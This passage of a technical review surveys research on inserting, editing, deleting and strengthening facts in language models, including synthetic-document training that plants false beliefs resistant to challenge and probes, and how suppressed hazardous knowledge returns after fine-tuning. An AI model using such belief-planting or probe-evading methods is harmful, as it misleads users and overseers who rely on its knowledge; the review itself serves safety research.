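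The researchers compared synthetic document finetuning with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the researchers used the set that worked best. AlphaEdit can only replace one object with another, so they had to split each description into single-sentence edits. This conversion may explain part of AlphaEdit's poor performance, although giving it more rewordings of each sentence did not reliably help.

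### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for how closely an inserted fact behaves like one from pretraining. They measure it in three ways.

Generality is whether the model uses a fact in tasks that don't ask about it. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the correct temperature is 350°F). The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Models changed by prompting or by synthetic documents mostly gave answers consistent with the false temperature, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

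When the researchers replaced the 40,000 varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that the effects of training generalized less. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to direct questions, but not its behaviour on practical tasks. The documents were meant to shift the model's attitudes, which may affect tasks less directly than a fact such as an oven temperature does.

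Robustness is whether the model sticks to an inserted fact when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact, and had another language model argue against the fact for four turns. Facts inserted by synthetic document finetuning held up well, except for the egregious ones, while those inserted by prompting or AlphaEdit did not.

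One false fact was that Kansas voters had passed an anti-abortion amendment in August 2022, when they had rejected it. After the warning about false training, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both gave the true result. The model trained on synthetic documents still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%.

In Qwen3 32B, a model built for reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before the answer did not consistently weaken the inserted facts, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Belief in the false facts fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search result supporting the false fact also swayed the original model, so the drop is better evidence of how models treat search results than of how firmly the false fact was inserted.

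The third measure uses probes to read the model's internal vectors. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 ordinary statements to tell true from false, then applied it to the inserted facts. After either prompting or synthetic document finetuning, the probe mostly classified the inserted fact as true and the original as false, except for the egregious facts. Passing this test is weak evidence of depth, because prompted facts also pass it even though they fail under pressure.

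Their adversarial probe was better at detecting false facts. They inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and used another 20 facts that they did not insert. For each of the 60 facts, they trained the probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. It caught most of the false facts, but it missed every synthetic-document fact dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

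The model does not necessarily treat a fact as false when the probe flags it. The probe may have picked up the style of the generated documents, which used words of surprise far more often than web pages do. It relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary a statement is.

All of these tests challenge the model without changing its weights. They show that a model can retain a fact from synthetic documents despite arguments against it, but unrelated fine-tuning could still erode that fact, as it does edits.

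### Facts that stay in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would treat any fact in a special part of the prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3 8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They then filled the tag with facts the model had never seen.

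An answer counted as a success only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the results came close to those of models trained separately on each fact, except on facts dated after the training cutoff. The model had no earlier knowledge of these and tended to attribute them to the prompt. When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the model abandoned it more often than a separately trained model did. In a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, about 90% of answers relied on the tagged fact, but at most 20% of answers did so without citing the prompt.

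Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the fact as false. They translated its internal vectors into words and measured how strongly terms such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. A false fact in the tag made these terms appear more strongly in the original model but not in the trained one, where the readings resembled those for true facts.

By the definitions used here, none of this is inserting, because the unseen facts never entered the weights and disappear with the prompt. The training taught the model a general way to get from the tag to the answer. A model can therefore pass several tests of belief depth without having stored the content, so those tests measure how a model uses a fact, not whether the fact is in its weights.

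### Whether overwriting deletes the old fact

When ROME edits faded in Wen and Zhang's experiments, the old answer usually didn't come back. For example, the original GPT-2 XL completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft", at a probability of 0.258. ROME changed the answer to "Apple", at 0.992. After two passes of further training on unrelated web text, the top three answers were "Intel" at 0.247, "Nokia" at 0.147 and "Google" at 0.08. Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the old knowledge.

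Cheng and colleagues found more mixed results. In one case, an edit had changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and the model answered "London" after fine-tuning. In another, an edit had changed the origin of an Indian television series to Poland, and fine-tuning restored the answer "India".

The fact that the old answer doesn't return is weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier example, an edit changed the value for Paris from (2, 0) to (0, 2). To restore the old value, later training would have to shift the layer's output by exactly (2, −2). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, and nothing about unrelated training favors that one direction. Such training is much more likely to degrade the new value, so that the model answers from general associations, for instance that phone software comes from technology companies.

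Llama 2's scores on CounterFact fit this account. The unedited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 20% of cases. AlphaEdit raised this score to 99% or more with 100 or 1,000 edits, and to about 87% with 10,000. Full fine-tuning then lowered it to about 48% at all three edit counts. We would expect a score near 50% if the model no longer had much tendency to favour either answer. If the old facts had returned, the score should have dropped back towards 20%.

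Training that does push towards the old answers can bring them back. In Guo and colleagues' relearning test, retraining on some athletes' true sports could restore many of the other athletes' sports that the researchers' edits had overwritten. ROME's change to Canada's capital also had no effect on the prompt that started from Ottawa. An edit can destroy the old association at one key and leave the same fact intact elsewhere.

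Synthetic documents also seem to leave the old fact in place. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, Qwen's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but Qwen still settled on 450°F. The model with the false inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Both versions were available, and which one the model produced depended on the form of the question. This kind of overwriting looks like an insertion combined with partial suppression of the old fact.

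### Whether strengthened facts last

Durability is the least tested property of strengthening. No experiment in this section first raised the probability of a fact the model already held and then trained the model on something else. The reinforcement learning studies measured recall only at the end of training.

A fact with 99% probability after a ROME edit lasted less well than pretrained facts averaging about 41%, so we shouldn't expect a strengthened fact to last merely because its probability is high. If a developer strengthened a fact by changing one layer, unrelated training could erode that change as it erodes any other edit. The fact would probably return to its earlier probability instead of disappearing, because the pretrained content would remain.

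Strengthening by reinforcement learning could behave differently because it seems to improve a route that many facts share. Later training that disturbed this route might weaken all of those facts together. Training on poorly stored facts could do this, because it shifts attention away from the subject of a question, according to Ghosal and colleagues' analysis. But many kinds of later training involve answering questions, which might preserve the route. A test would need to track the strengthened facts, and untouched facts with the same starting probability, through the same later training.

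### Late changes and shallow changes

Deletions that are reversed and edits that fade may have a common cause. In pretraining, a model learns a fact from many documents with varied wording, and it appears to store the fact across many layers. Later changes are usually brief and narrow. Wen and Zhang think this is a likely reason edits fade, since an edit alters only a few layers and often uses one wording. The explanation also fits Deeb and Roger's finding that two of their deletion methods seemed to remove invented birthdays they had inserted by fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, how easily a change is undone depends on when and how a developer makes it, not on whether it adds or removes a fact.

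The comparison is not yet fair, because researchers test the operations differently. They usually retrain a model on related facts to see whether a deletion lasts, but train it on unrelated material to see whether an edit does. Unrelated training has had mixed effects on deletions. In the experiments on inhibiting neurons, it restored many of the facts deleted by gradient ascent in Qwen but produced no clear recovery in Llama.

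Timing alone also doesn't fully explain whether inserted knowledge lasts. Synthetic document finetuning is applied as late as ROME or AlphaEdit, yet the facts it inserts hold up far better when challenged. The size of the weight change is not the main difference either. Slocum and colleagues found that LoRA adapters of rank one, the same rank as a ROME edit, could insert facts firmly if they were trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one. Unlike a ROME edit, these adapters were trained on thousands of varied texts.

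Cheng and colleagues also found that, among edits made by the same methods, those that survived fine-tuning had moved the model's internal vectors further than those that disappeared. They compared only 20 prompts of each kind. The surviving edits also tended to have common words such as "English" or "piano" as their new answers, so they may have lasted because common words are easier to retain.

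## How far each operation spreads to other knowledge

A change to one fact should reach some other facts and leave the rest alone. If a developer edits a model so that Lyon is the capital of France, the model should stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital, but it should still correctly name the painter of the Mona Lisa. An operation can spread too little, if it misses facts that follow from the change, or too far, if it disturbs unrelated facts.

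### Editing and unlearning the same facts

Luo and colleagues compared the spread of editing and unlearning in 13 models, with between 1 billion and 123 billion parameters. They built their tests around facts from four school subjects:

- Biology: the discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953.
- Economics: the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment.
- History: the signing of the Declaration of Independence in 1776.
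- Physics: Einstein's publication of general relativity in 1915.

GPT-4o arranged the knowledge around each fact in three levels. The root level has broad questions, such as what the double helix is. The intermediate level covers the fact's role in its field, such as how it changed molecular biology. The leaf level covers specific consequences, such as its effect on forensic science. At each level, the researchers used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn, which trains the model on replacement answers, for unlearning. They used between 1 and 10,000 training samples. They tested the models with four-option questions that were direct, reversed, required an intermediate step, or included misleading claims.

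Luo and colleagues conclude that editing changes related facts too much and unlearning changes them too little. They also asked open-ended questions and sorted the failures into six kinds. The table gives each kind's percentage, with examples from an attempt to change the model's date for the DNA discovery to 1955.

| Kind of failure | Example | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-forgetting | The model still answers 1953 | 20 | 35 |
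| Over-spreading | The date for RNA changes too | 35 | 15 |
| Contradiction | The model gives both 1953 and 1955 | 30 | 12 |
| Damage to unrelated knowledge | The model makes errors about cell structure | 18 | 10 |
| Worse instruction-following | The model can't explain DNA replication step by step | 22 | 18 |
| Invention | The model describes a molecule called "X-DNA" | 5 | 4 |

The editing column adds up to 130%, so some failures must count under more than one heading.

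General tests showed much smaller differences. Accuracy at following instructions fell from 63.0% to 48.6% after editing and from 62.9% to 49.1% after unlearning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, both groups averaged about 76%.

### Rotating and shrinking the weights

Luo and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. They split each weight matrix W into three parts with a singular value decomposition:

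W = UΣVᵀ

Vᵀ separates the input into perpendicular directions, Σ stretches or shrinks each one, and U determines where each one points in the output. Changing Σ therefore rescales directions, while changing U or V rotates them. The researchers report that editing mostly rotates directions and rescales them slightly, while unlearning mostly shrinks some of them. They argue that rotation redirects nearby facts along with the target, whereas shrinking weakens the target without changing related facts.

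Different targets could produce this pattern even if the method were the same. In the earlier example with Paris and Lyon, overwriting changed the value for Paris from (2, 0) to (0, 2), which is a pure rotation, while deleting shrank it to (0, 0). So even if overwriting and deleting are the same operation, we would expect overwriting to rotate the value and deleting to shrink it.

The measurements also fit the description poorly. After editing, the directions in U and V stayed very similar to the original ones, so they can't have rotated much. After unlearning they were less similar, which suggests they rotated more. Unlearning also moved the models' internal vectors further than editing did, even though it changed related answers less. With 10,000 samples, the distance from the original model was 0.948 for unlearning and 0.633 for editing, on a logarithmic scale that the researchers adjusted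 to run from 0 to 1.

### Problems with the comparison

AlphaEdit and ReLearn differ in much more than their targets, since AlphaEdit calculates a weight change directly and ReLearn trains the model on text. Luo and colleagues also set up unlearning to redirect the model to a new answer and then preserve that answer. Both methods were overwriting by the definitions used here, so the experiment provides little evidence about deleting.

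They repeated the tests with gradient ascent and with another editing method, MEND, and say the pattern held. But they report only the accuracy at each level for these tests, not how far a change spread from one fact to another. The gradient ascent results also differed by subject. As the number of samples grew from 1 to 10,000, accuracy on the root-level history questions fell from 16.67% to zero, while accuracy on the root-level economics questions rose from 29.17% to 37.5%.

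The measures of spread are a bigger problem. Luo and colleagues test both operations with questions that take an intermediate step, but they use the share of wrong answers as a proxy for over-spreading after editing and the share of right answers as a proxy for under-spreading after unlearning. If both operations left a model with 75% accuracy on these questions, editing would score 25% for over-spreading and unlearning would score 75% for under-spreading. The published graphs show a similar pattern, with over-spreading between about 18% and 28% and under-spreading between about 72% and 82%. The paper also lists these questions among those whose answers should change, so a wrong answer after an edit could mean that the edit spread too little.

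The accuracies are also coarse. They move in steps of 4.17 points, which implies 24 questions per score, so a score of 25% has a standard error of about 9 points. The main editing results for 1,000 and 10,000 samples are identical, so the largest training size adds no information. All the questions in a test concern a single fact, so the finding that historical facts are hard to change may only reflect how well models have learned the date 1776.

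The paper is also inconsistent about the levels. Editing over-spreads most at higher levels according to its introduction, but at lower levels according to its results section. The question of when scientists discovered the double helix appears as a leaf in one place and as a root in another.

Some of the apparent over-spreading may be a general breakdown of the model. After edits with ten samples, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored between 23% and 26% on MMLU, compared with about 73% after one sample. The 123-billion-parameter Mistral, the largest model in the study, fell from about 82% to between 23% and 27%. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B hardly changed, so size alone does not protect a model.

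A collapsed model can appear to have learned the edit. An MMLU score of exactly 22.95% recurs in the Gemma and Mistral results, often alongside 45.83% on the edited history questions or 54.17% on the economics ones. Models that chose the same answer letter for every question would produce these scores.

Finally, the researchers edited or unlearned five facts in a row. Accuracy on the first edited fact fell from 55.0% to 53.5% after five edits, while accuracy on the first unlearned fact fell from 54.2% to 27.2% after five rounds of unlearning. They conclude that unlearning is inherently more disruptive than editing, although they present it as less disruptive in their main results. The evidence shows that editing and unlearning methods can have different side effects, but it doesn't establish which operation spreads further.

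### New text that leaks into unrelated answers

Inserted knowledge can spread too far after a model is trained on a single text. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fanciful passage about hurricanes that ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

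The researchers call this priming. They wrote 1,320 texts, each containing one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. The texts ranged from plain facts to randomly shuffled words. They trained on each text separately by slipping it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. For each keyword they then calculated

priming = average of p_after(keyword | prompt) / p_before(keyword | prompt)

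over prompts on the same theme but unrelated to the text. If the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt would contribute a score of 100. A high score doesn't necessarily change the answer, since 0.01 is still small, but the models did produce the keywords more often.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in the new text before training on it. Priming usually occurred when this probability was below about 0.001, with very little above that threshold. This held for each of the 12 keywords separately, so it wasn't simply an effect of rare words such as "vermilion". It also held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The pattern appeared after just three presentations of a text, even with 20 batches between them. Priming was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries after a text about a colour.

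Sun and colleagues could not find the mechanism behind priming. Priming rose with how well the model memorized the text in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, so the results only partly support the explanation that a surprising word needs a larger change to learn and that this change spills over. The push on an answer's logit doesn't explain the threshold either, because it is almost the same at a probability of 0.001 as at 0.00001.

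Two methods reduced the priming. One is to rewrite the text with intermediate ideas that lead up to the surprising word, which makes the word easier to predict. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the word's low probability causes priming, although the rewriting also changed other features of the text.

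The other remedy is to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes and keep the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut median priming by 96% while leaving memorization largely intact. Surprisingly, keeping only the largest 15% of the changes had also preserved memorization, but the priming remained too. The model seems to have learned the text redundantly, and the largest changes caused most of the priming. Document markers in synthetic document finetuning address a similar problem by limiting when an inserted fact comes up.

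### Why learning new facts displaces old ones

Leakage makes a model overuse a new fact. Training on many new facts can also make it forget old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* traces the 15-point loss mentioned earlier to how much the model already knows about its training material. The researchers asked a model each question 20 times, each time with different worked examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four grades:

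- Highly known: the model is always right.
- Maybe known: it is often right.
- Weakly known: it is right only occasionally.
- Unknown: it is never right.

They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other highly known facts. In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format and accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. Accuracy fell as the model began to learn the unknown facts, but stayed stable when they trained only on highly known facts. The table shows what happened when they changed only part of the network.

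| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown facts, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, MLPs only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and unknown facts, attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only, all weights | Not applicable | 95.8% |

The result fits the view that inserting mainly adds content to the MLPs, and suggests that the new content interferes with what is already there. Training on known facts, which is close to strengthening, did no such damage here. But the main experiment left out facts from the two middle grades, which are the ones a developer would normally strengthen. The reinforcement learning results described earlier are better evidence that strengthening can spread usefully, because recall also improved on questions outside the training data.

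The model might forget because it runs out of capacity or because it learns to answer questions regardless of what it knows. To test these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. One group of places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and the other had random codes. The model learned all of them, so the two groups should have used similar capacity and taught the same habit of answering.

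Teaching a model about a million new places cut its accuracy on facts it already knew by 39 points when the places had realistic names, and by no more than 4 points when the names were codes. At 10,000 places, the researchers also tried names that mixed the two styles. The model forgot more when its internal vectors for the new names were more similar to those for real cities.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
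|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The paper explains this with the same arithmetic as the rank-one edit. Learning a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old subject by roughly

learning rate × (answer term) × (k_newᵀk_old)

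where the k's are the keys of the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score for Greece when someone asks about Milan. If the keys have length 1, the total interference from M new facts depends on M times the average squared overlap.

The similarities in the table can't be the overlaps in that formula. A million codes with an average similarity of 0.45 would add up to an interference of at least 200,000, while 10,000 realistic names could add up to at most 10,000. Yet the realistic names caused more forgetting. Perhaps much of the similarity comes from a component that all names share and that doesn't cause interference. ROME's formula gives less weight to such shared directions through the matrix C⁻¹.

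The interference caused by inserting facts can mostly be avoided. One remedy penalised the model during training when its output probabilities drifted from those of a copy that had learned only the question format. This reduced the loss on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes in the weights directly was much less effective. According to the paper, some of the lost facts may still be in the weights, so inserting one fact may suppress another rather than remove it.

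### Gradients that help or harm other facts

Overlap between names predicts interference for one kind of fact. Gradients offer a more general account. Let g_old be the gradient of the model's loss on facts it already knows, and g_new the gradient for the facts it is about to learn. After one small training step with learning rate η, the loss on the old facts changes by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new)

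Learning the new facts improves the model's recall of the old ones if the gradients for the two sets point in similar directions, and harms it if they point in opposite directions.

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen and Llama models on questions each had answered wrongly from four sets of exam questions, then retested each model on those it had answered correctly. They took the correctly answered questions whose gradients conflicted with those of the training questions and ranked them by the strength of the conflict. On MMLU, Qwen 2.5 1.5B forgot 48.9% of the third with the strongest conflict and 1.4% of the third with the weakest.

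The dot product is a sum over individual weights, so the update to each weight separately raises or lowers the loss on the old facts. Suppose a model has three weights, with g_old = (2, −1, 1) and g_new = (1, 2, −3). Multiplying the entries gives 2, −2 and −3, which add up to −3, so the loss on the old facts rises by 3η. Freezing the two weights with negative products leaves 2, so the loss on the old facts falls by 2η instead. Freezing them also slows learning, because the loss on the new facts falls by only η instead of 14η, where 14 is the squared length of g_new.

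Yang and colleagues found that roughly 50–75% of a model's weights conflicted with the old questions and 25–50% helped. Their method changes only the helpful weights at each step. On MMLU, Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned 168 questions with this method and forgot none. With ordinary fine-tuning, it learned the same number but forgot 188.

That perfect score depends on calculating gradients for the same questions used to measure forgetting. With access to only some of the old questions, the method still reduced forgetting by 59–82% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But the method doesn't identify permanently harmful weights. If the signs of the gradients were unrelated, about half the weights would conflict by chance. The set of helpful weights also changed after training on one set of questions, with fewer weights helping on that set and more helping on the others.

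The same calculation connects inserting to deleting. Gradient ascent reverses the step, so the sign in the formula becomes positive, and deleting a fact harms the same facts that strengthening it would improve, those whose gradients agree with it. For one small step, deleting and strengthening by gradient spread equally far in opposite directions, as the one-operation view would predict. Over many steps their effects differ, because the gradient shrinks during strengthening but grows during gradient ascent.

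### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Inserting facts can also change a model's general behavior. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small assistant models on 9,600 questions and answers from either biomedical articles or technical documents about energy and engineering. Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points on MMLU, but by an average of 35 points on four tests of instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and code that required the models to write out their answers.

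The models' median reply to an instruction had shrunk from 190 words to 20. When a prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter encouraging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence and started it with a capital. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions.

This side effect seems to come more from the form of the training data than from the new facts. Fine-tuning on short answers to familiar questions might also cause it, but the experiment didn't test this. The side effect also shows why a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that an operation left the rest of a model unchanged.

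As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose saving the original model's answers to general instructions and training the new model to keep similar probabilities on them. This cut the average loss across five general tests, including MMLU, from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before. Applying the same kind of constraint to the new factual answers instead still left a loss of 20.6 points. As with the invented cities, keeping the model's outputs close to their old values prevented much of the damage, but only when developers did so in the right contexts.

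### Questions that mix deleted and retained knowledge

Deletion tests usually cover the deleted subject and the knowledge to keep in separate questions, but real questions can involve both. Botulinum toxin, for example, is a possible biological weapon and the active ingredient in Botox, so a question about treating migraines could involve knowledge that a developer wanted to delete.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in the *BLUR* benchmark by putting a question about deleted material and an unrelated question in the same prompt. They scored how much of the original model's answer to the unrelated question survived, from 0 to 1. The table compares the scores when the unrelated question was asked alone and in the mixed prompt, after deletion by gradient ascent or negative preference optimization (NPO).

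| Deleted subject and method | Unrelated question alone | In the mixed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Hazardous knowledge, gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Hazardous knowledge, NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.19 | 0.05 |

In one case, a model that had lost hazardous biological knowledge could still give a mostly readable account of Euler's theorem in number theory. When the prompt also contained a question about norovirus, the model no longer explained the theorem.

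Some of the drop may come from asking two questions at once. Hu and colleagues don't report this score for the original model on mixed prompts, so we can't tell how much. The scores for unrelated questions asked alone are also low, but they measure shared wording, so a correct answer in different words would lose points.

Signs of damage also appeared without mixed prompts. The researchers measured the perplexity of each answer under the original model, which is high when that model assigns the text a low probability. After gradient ascent on hazardous knowledge, perplexity on unrelated questions rose from 1.4 to 108. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model reduced it only to 69. After the Harry Potter deletion, it rose only from 1.5 to 1.8, so the extent of the damage depended heavily on the subject or the training set-up.

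The researchers also took MMLU questions on other subjects and replaced wrong options with terms from the deleted subject. For example, one option in an algebra question became "Mpro", the name of a viral protein. This hardly affected models treated with gradient ascent or negative preference optimization, perhaps because these methods had made such terms unlikely. But the score of a model treated with RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%.

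Deletion can therefore disturb unrelated answers when the prompt also mentions the deleted subject, yet miss other wordings of the fact it was meant to delete. We would expect this from a block triggered by surface cues rather than by the links between facts.

### Editing and deleting in one model

A developer may need to correct one fact and delete another in the same model. Luo and colleagues tested five-step sequences of only edits or only deletions, but the rank-one formula shows how an edit and a deletion could conflict.

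In the earlier example, the keys for Paris and Lyon have an overlap of 0.6. If Lyon's value starts at (1.2, 0.8), overwriting the value for Paris with (0, 2) shifts Lyon's value to (0, 2) as well. Deleting Lyon's value then shifts the value for Paris to (0, 0.8), which removes more than half of the edit. If the deletion comes first, the edit to Paris moves Lyon's value from zero to about (−0.8, 1.5). In either order, the second operation succeeds completely but disrupts the first.

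Solving for both changes at once avoids this problem. A single new matrix can return (0, 2) for Paris and (0, 0) for Lyon, because their keys point in different directions. The more alike two keys are, the larger the change to the matrix must be, and the more it alters the output for other subjects.

Methods based on training could conflict through wording as well as through keys. A deletion that suppresses a sentence template might also block a newly inserted answer that uses it. In the experiment with invented authors, training on other people's names brought back the deleted names, so a harmless insertion in the same format might undo an earlier deletion.

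## Choosing between the operations for safety purposes

For safety, a developer may want to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, give it a particular belief, or make it recall true information more reliably. Keeping knowledge out is the hardest of the three because someone may try to recover it.

### When suppression is enough

Suppression can be enough if only the developer can retrain the model. People who use a model through an interface can only send it prompts, and the developer can filter those prompts, check the answers and withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the developer can't recall the copies.

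According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, suppression is enough for copyrighted text, where the danger is word-for-word repetition, but hazardous knowledge requires complete removal, which no method in the survey reliably achieves. Requiring complete removal seems too strict for a model behind an interface, where suppression is one safeguard among several. But on its own, suppression stops only casual questioning, and a determined user can search systematically for prompts that get around it.

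Suppressed knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used RMU on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and cut its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material left out, and accuracy rose to 78.3%. A developer who keeps training a model after suppressing knowledge should repeat the tests on the finished model. If customers can fine-tune the model through the interface, it needs nearly the same protection as a model with published weights.

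### Filtering the training data

The most direct alternative to deleting knowledge is never to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their full filter has three steps:

1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
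2. The filter keeps every document that contains fewer than two of these terms, which is more than 90% of them.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, judges the rest.

For the main part of training, the researchers skipped the third step and dropped every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the total. Even the full filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models did no worse on general tests.

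The filtered models resisted retraining more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. The researchers retrained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

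O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be harder to collect.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the passage, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. The developer of a model behind an interface could make use of this weakness by giving trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

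The main drawback of filtering is that it also removes useful text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the precision of the hazardous-biology filter at 44%, so more than half of the documents it removed were harmless. Filtering also can't help with a model that has already been trained. By 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter harmful material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

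### Confining a topic to removable weights

A developer can also let the model learn a dangerous topic in a part of the network that is easy to remove. In ordinary training, each text can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text, so that texts on the dangerous topic mainly change a chosen set of weights, which the developer can then delete.

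Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and set out to remove biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for it. With θ_b for the reserved weights and θ_r for the rest, training works like this:

- On articles labelled as biology, the model calculates the gradient for all its weights, but the update uses only (∇θ_b, 0). The other weights don't change.
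- On a tenth of the other articles, the model runs with θ_b set to zero, so it learns to work without the reserved weights.
- On all remaining articles, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer sets θ_b to zero permanently.

To measure resistance, the researchers retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after filtering out biology articles, and 350 after also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also took 350 steps after selective gradient masking, which let the model keep more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did. Training with masking needed about 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

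Masking also tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. A filter would have let the model learn from all 144 million. Masking probably does better because once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too.

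Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once. They gave each layer a main MLP and small extra modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where Eᵢ is a module and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The main module is always on. Since the developer can switch each of the other four on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A hospital's version could include virology and leave out nuclear physics. Filtering would need a separate training run for every version.

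When half the data had no labels, the modular model did about as well on the removed topics as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did about as well as one 85% of the way through. When all the data had labels, the modular approach removed knowledge about as well as filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters, and the removal became more complete as the models grew. But the retraining test used only about half a million tokens, so it represents a weak attacker. Roland and colleagues also don't know how later instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would affect the separation.

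Each of these methods has to be in place before pretraining starts, so the developer must predict which topics will be dangerous. Shilov and colleagues tested small models and measured only how well the models predicted text, so their results don't show that masking would remove a dangerous skill from a large model.

### Moving knowledge after training

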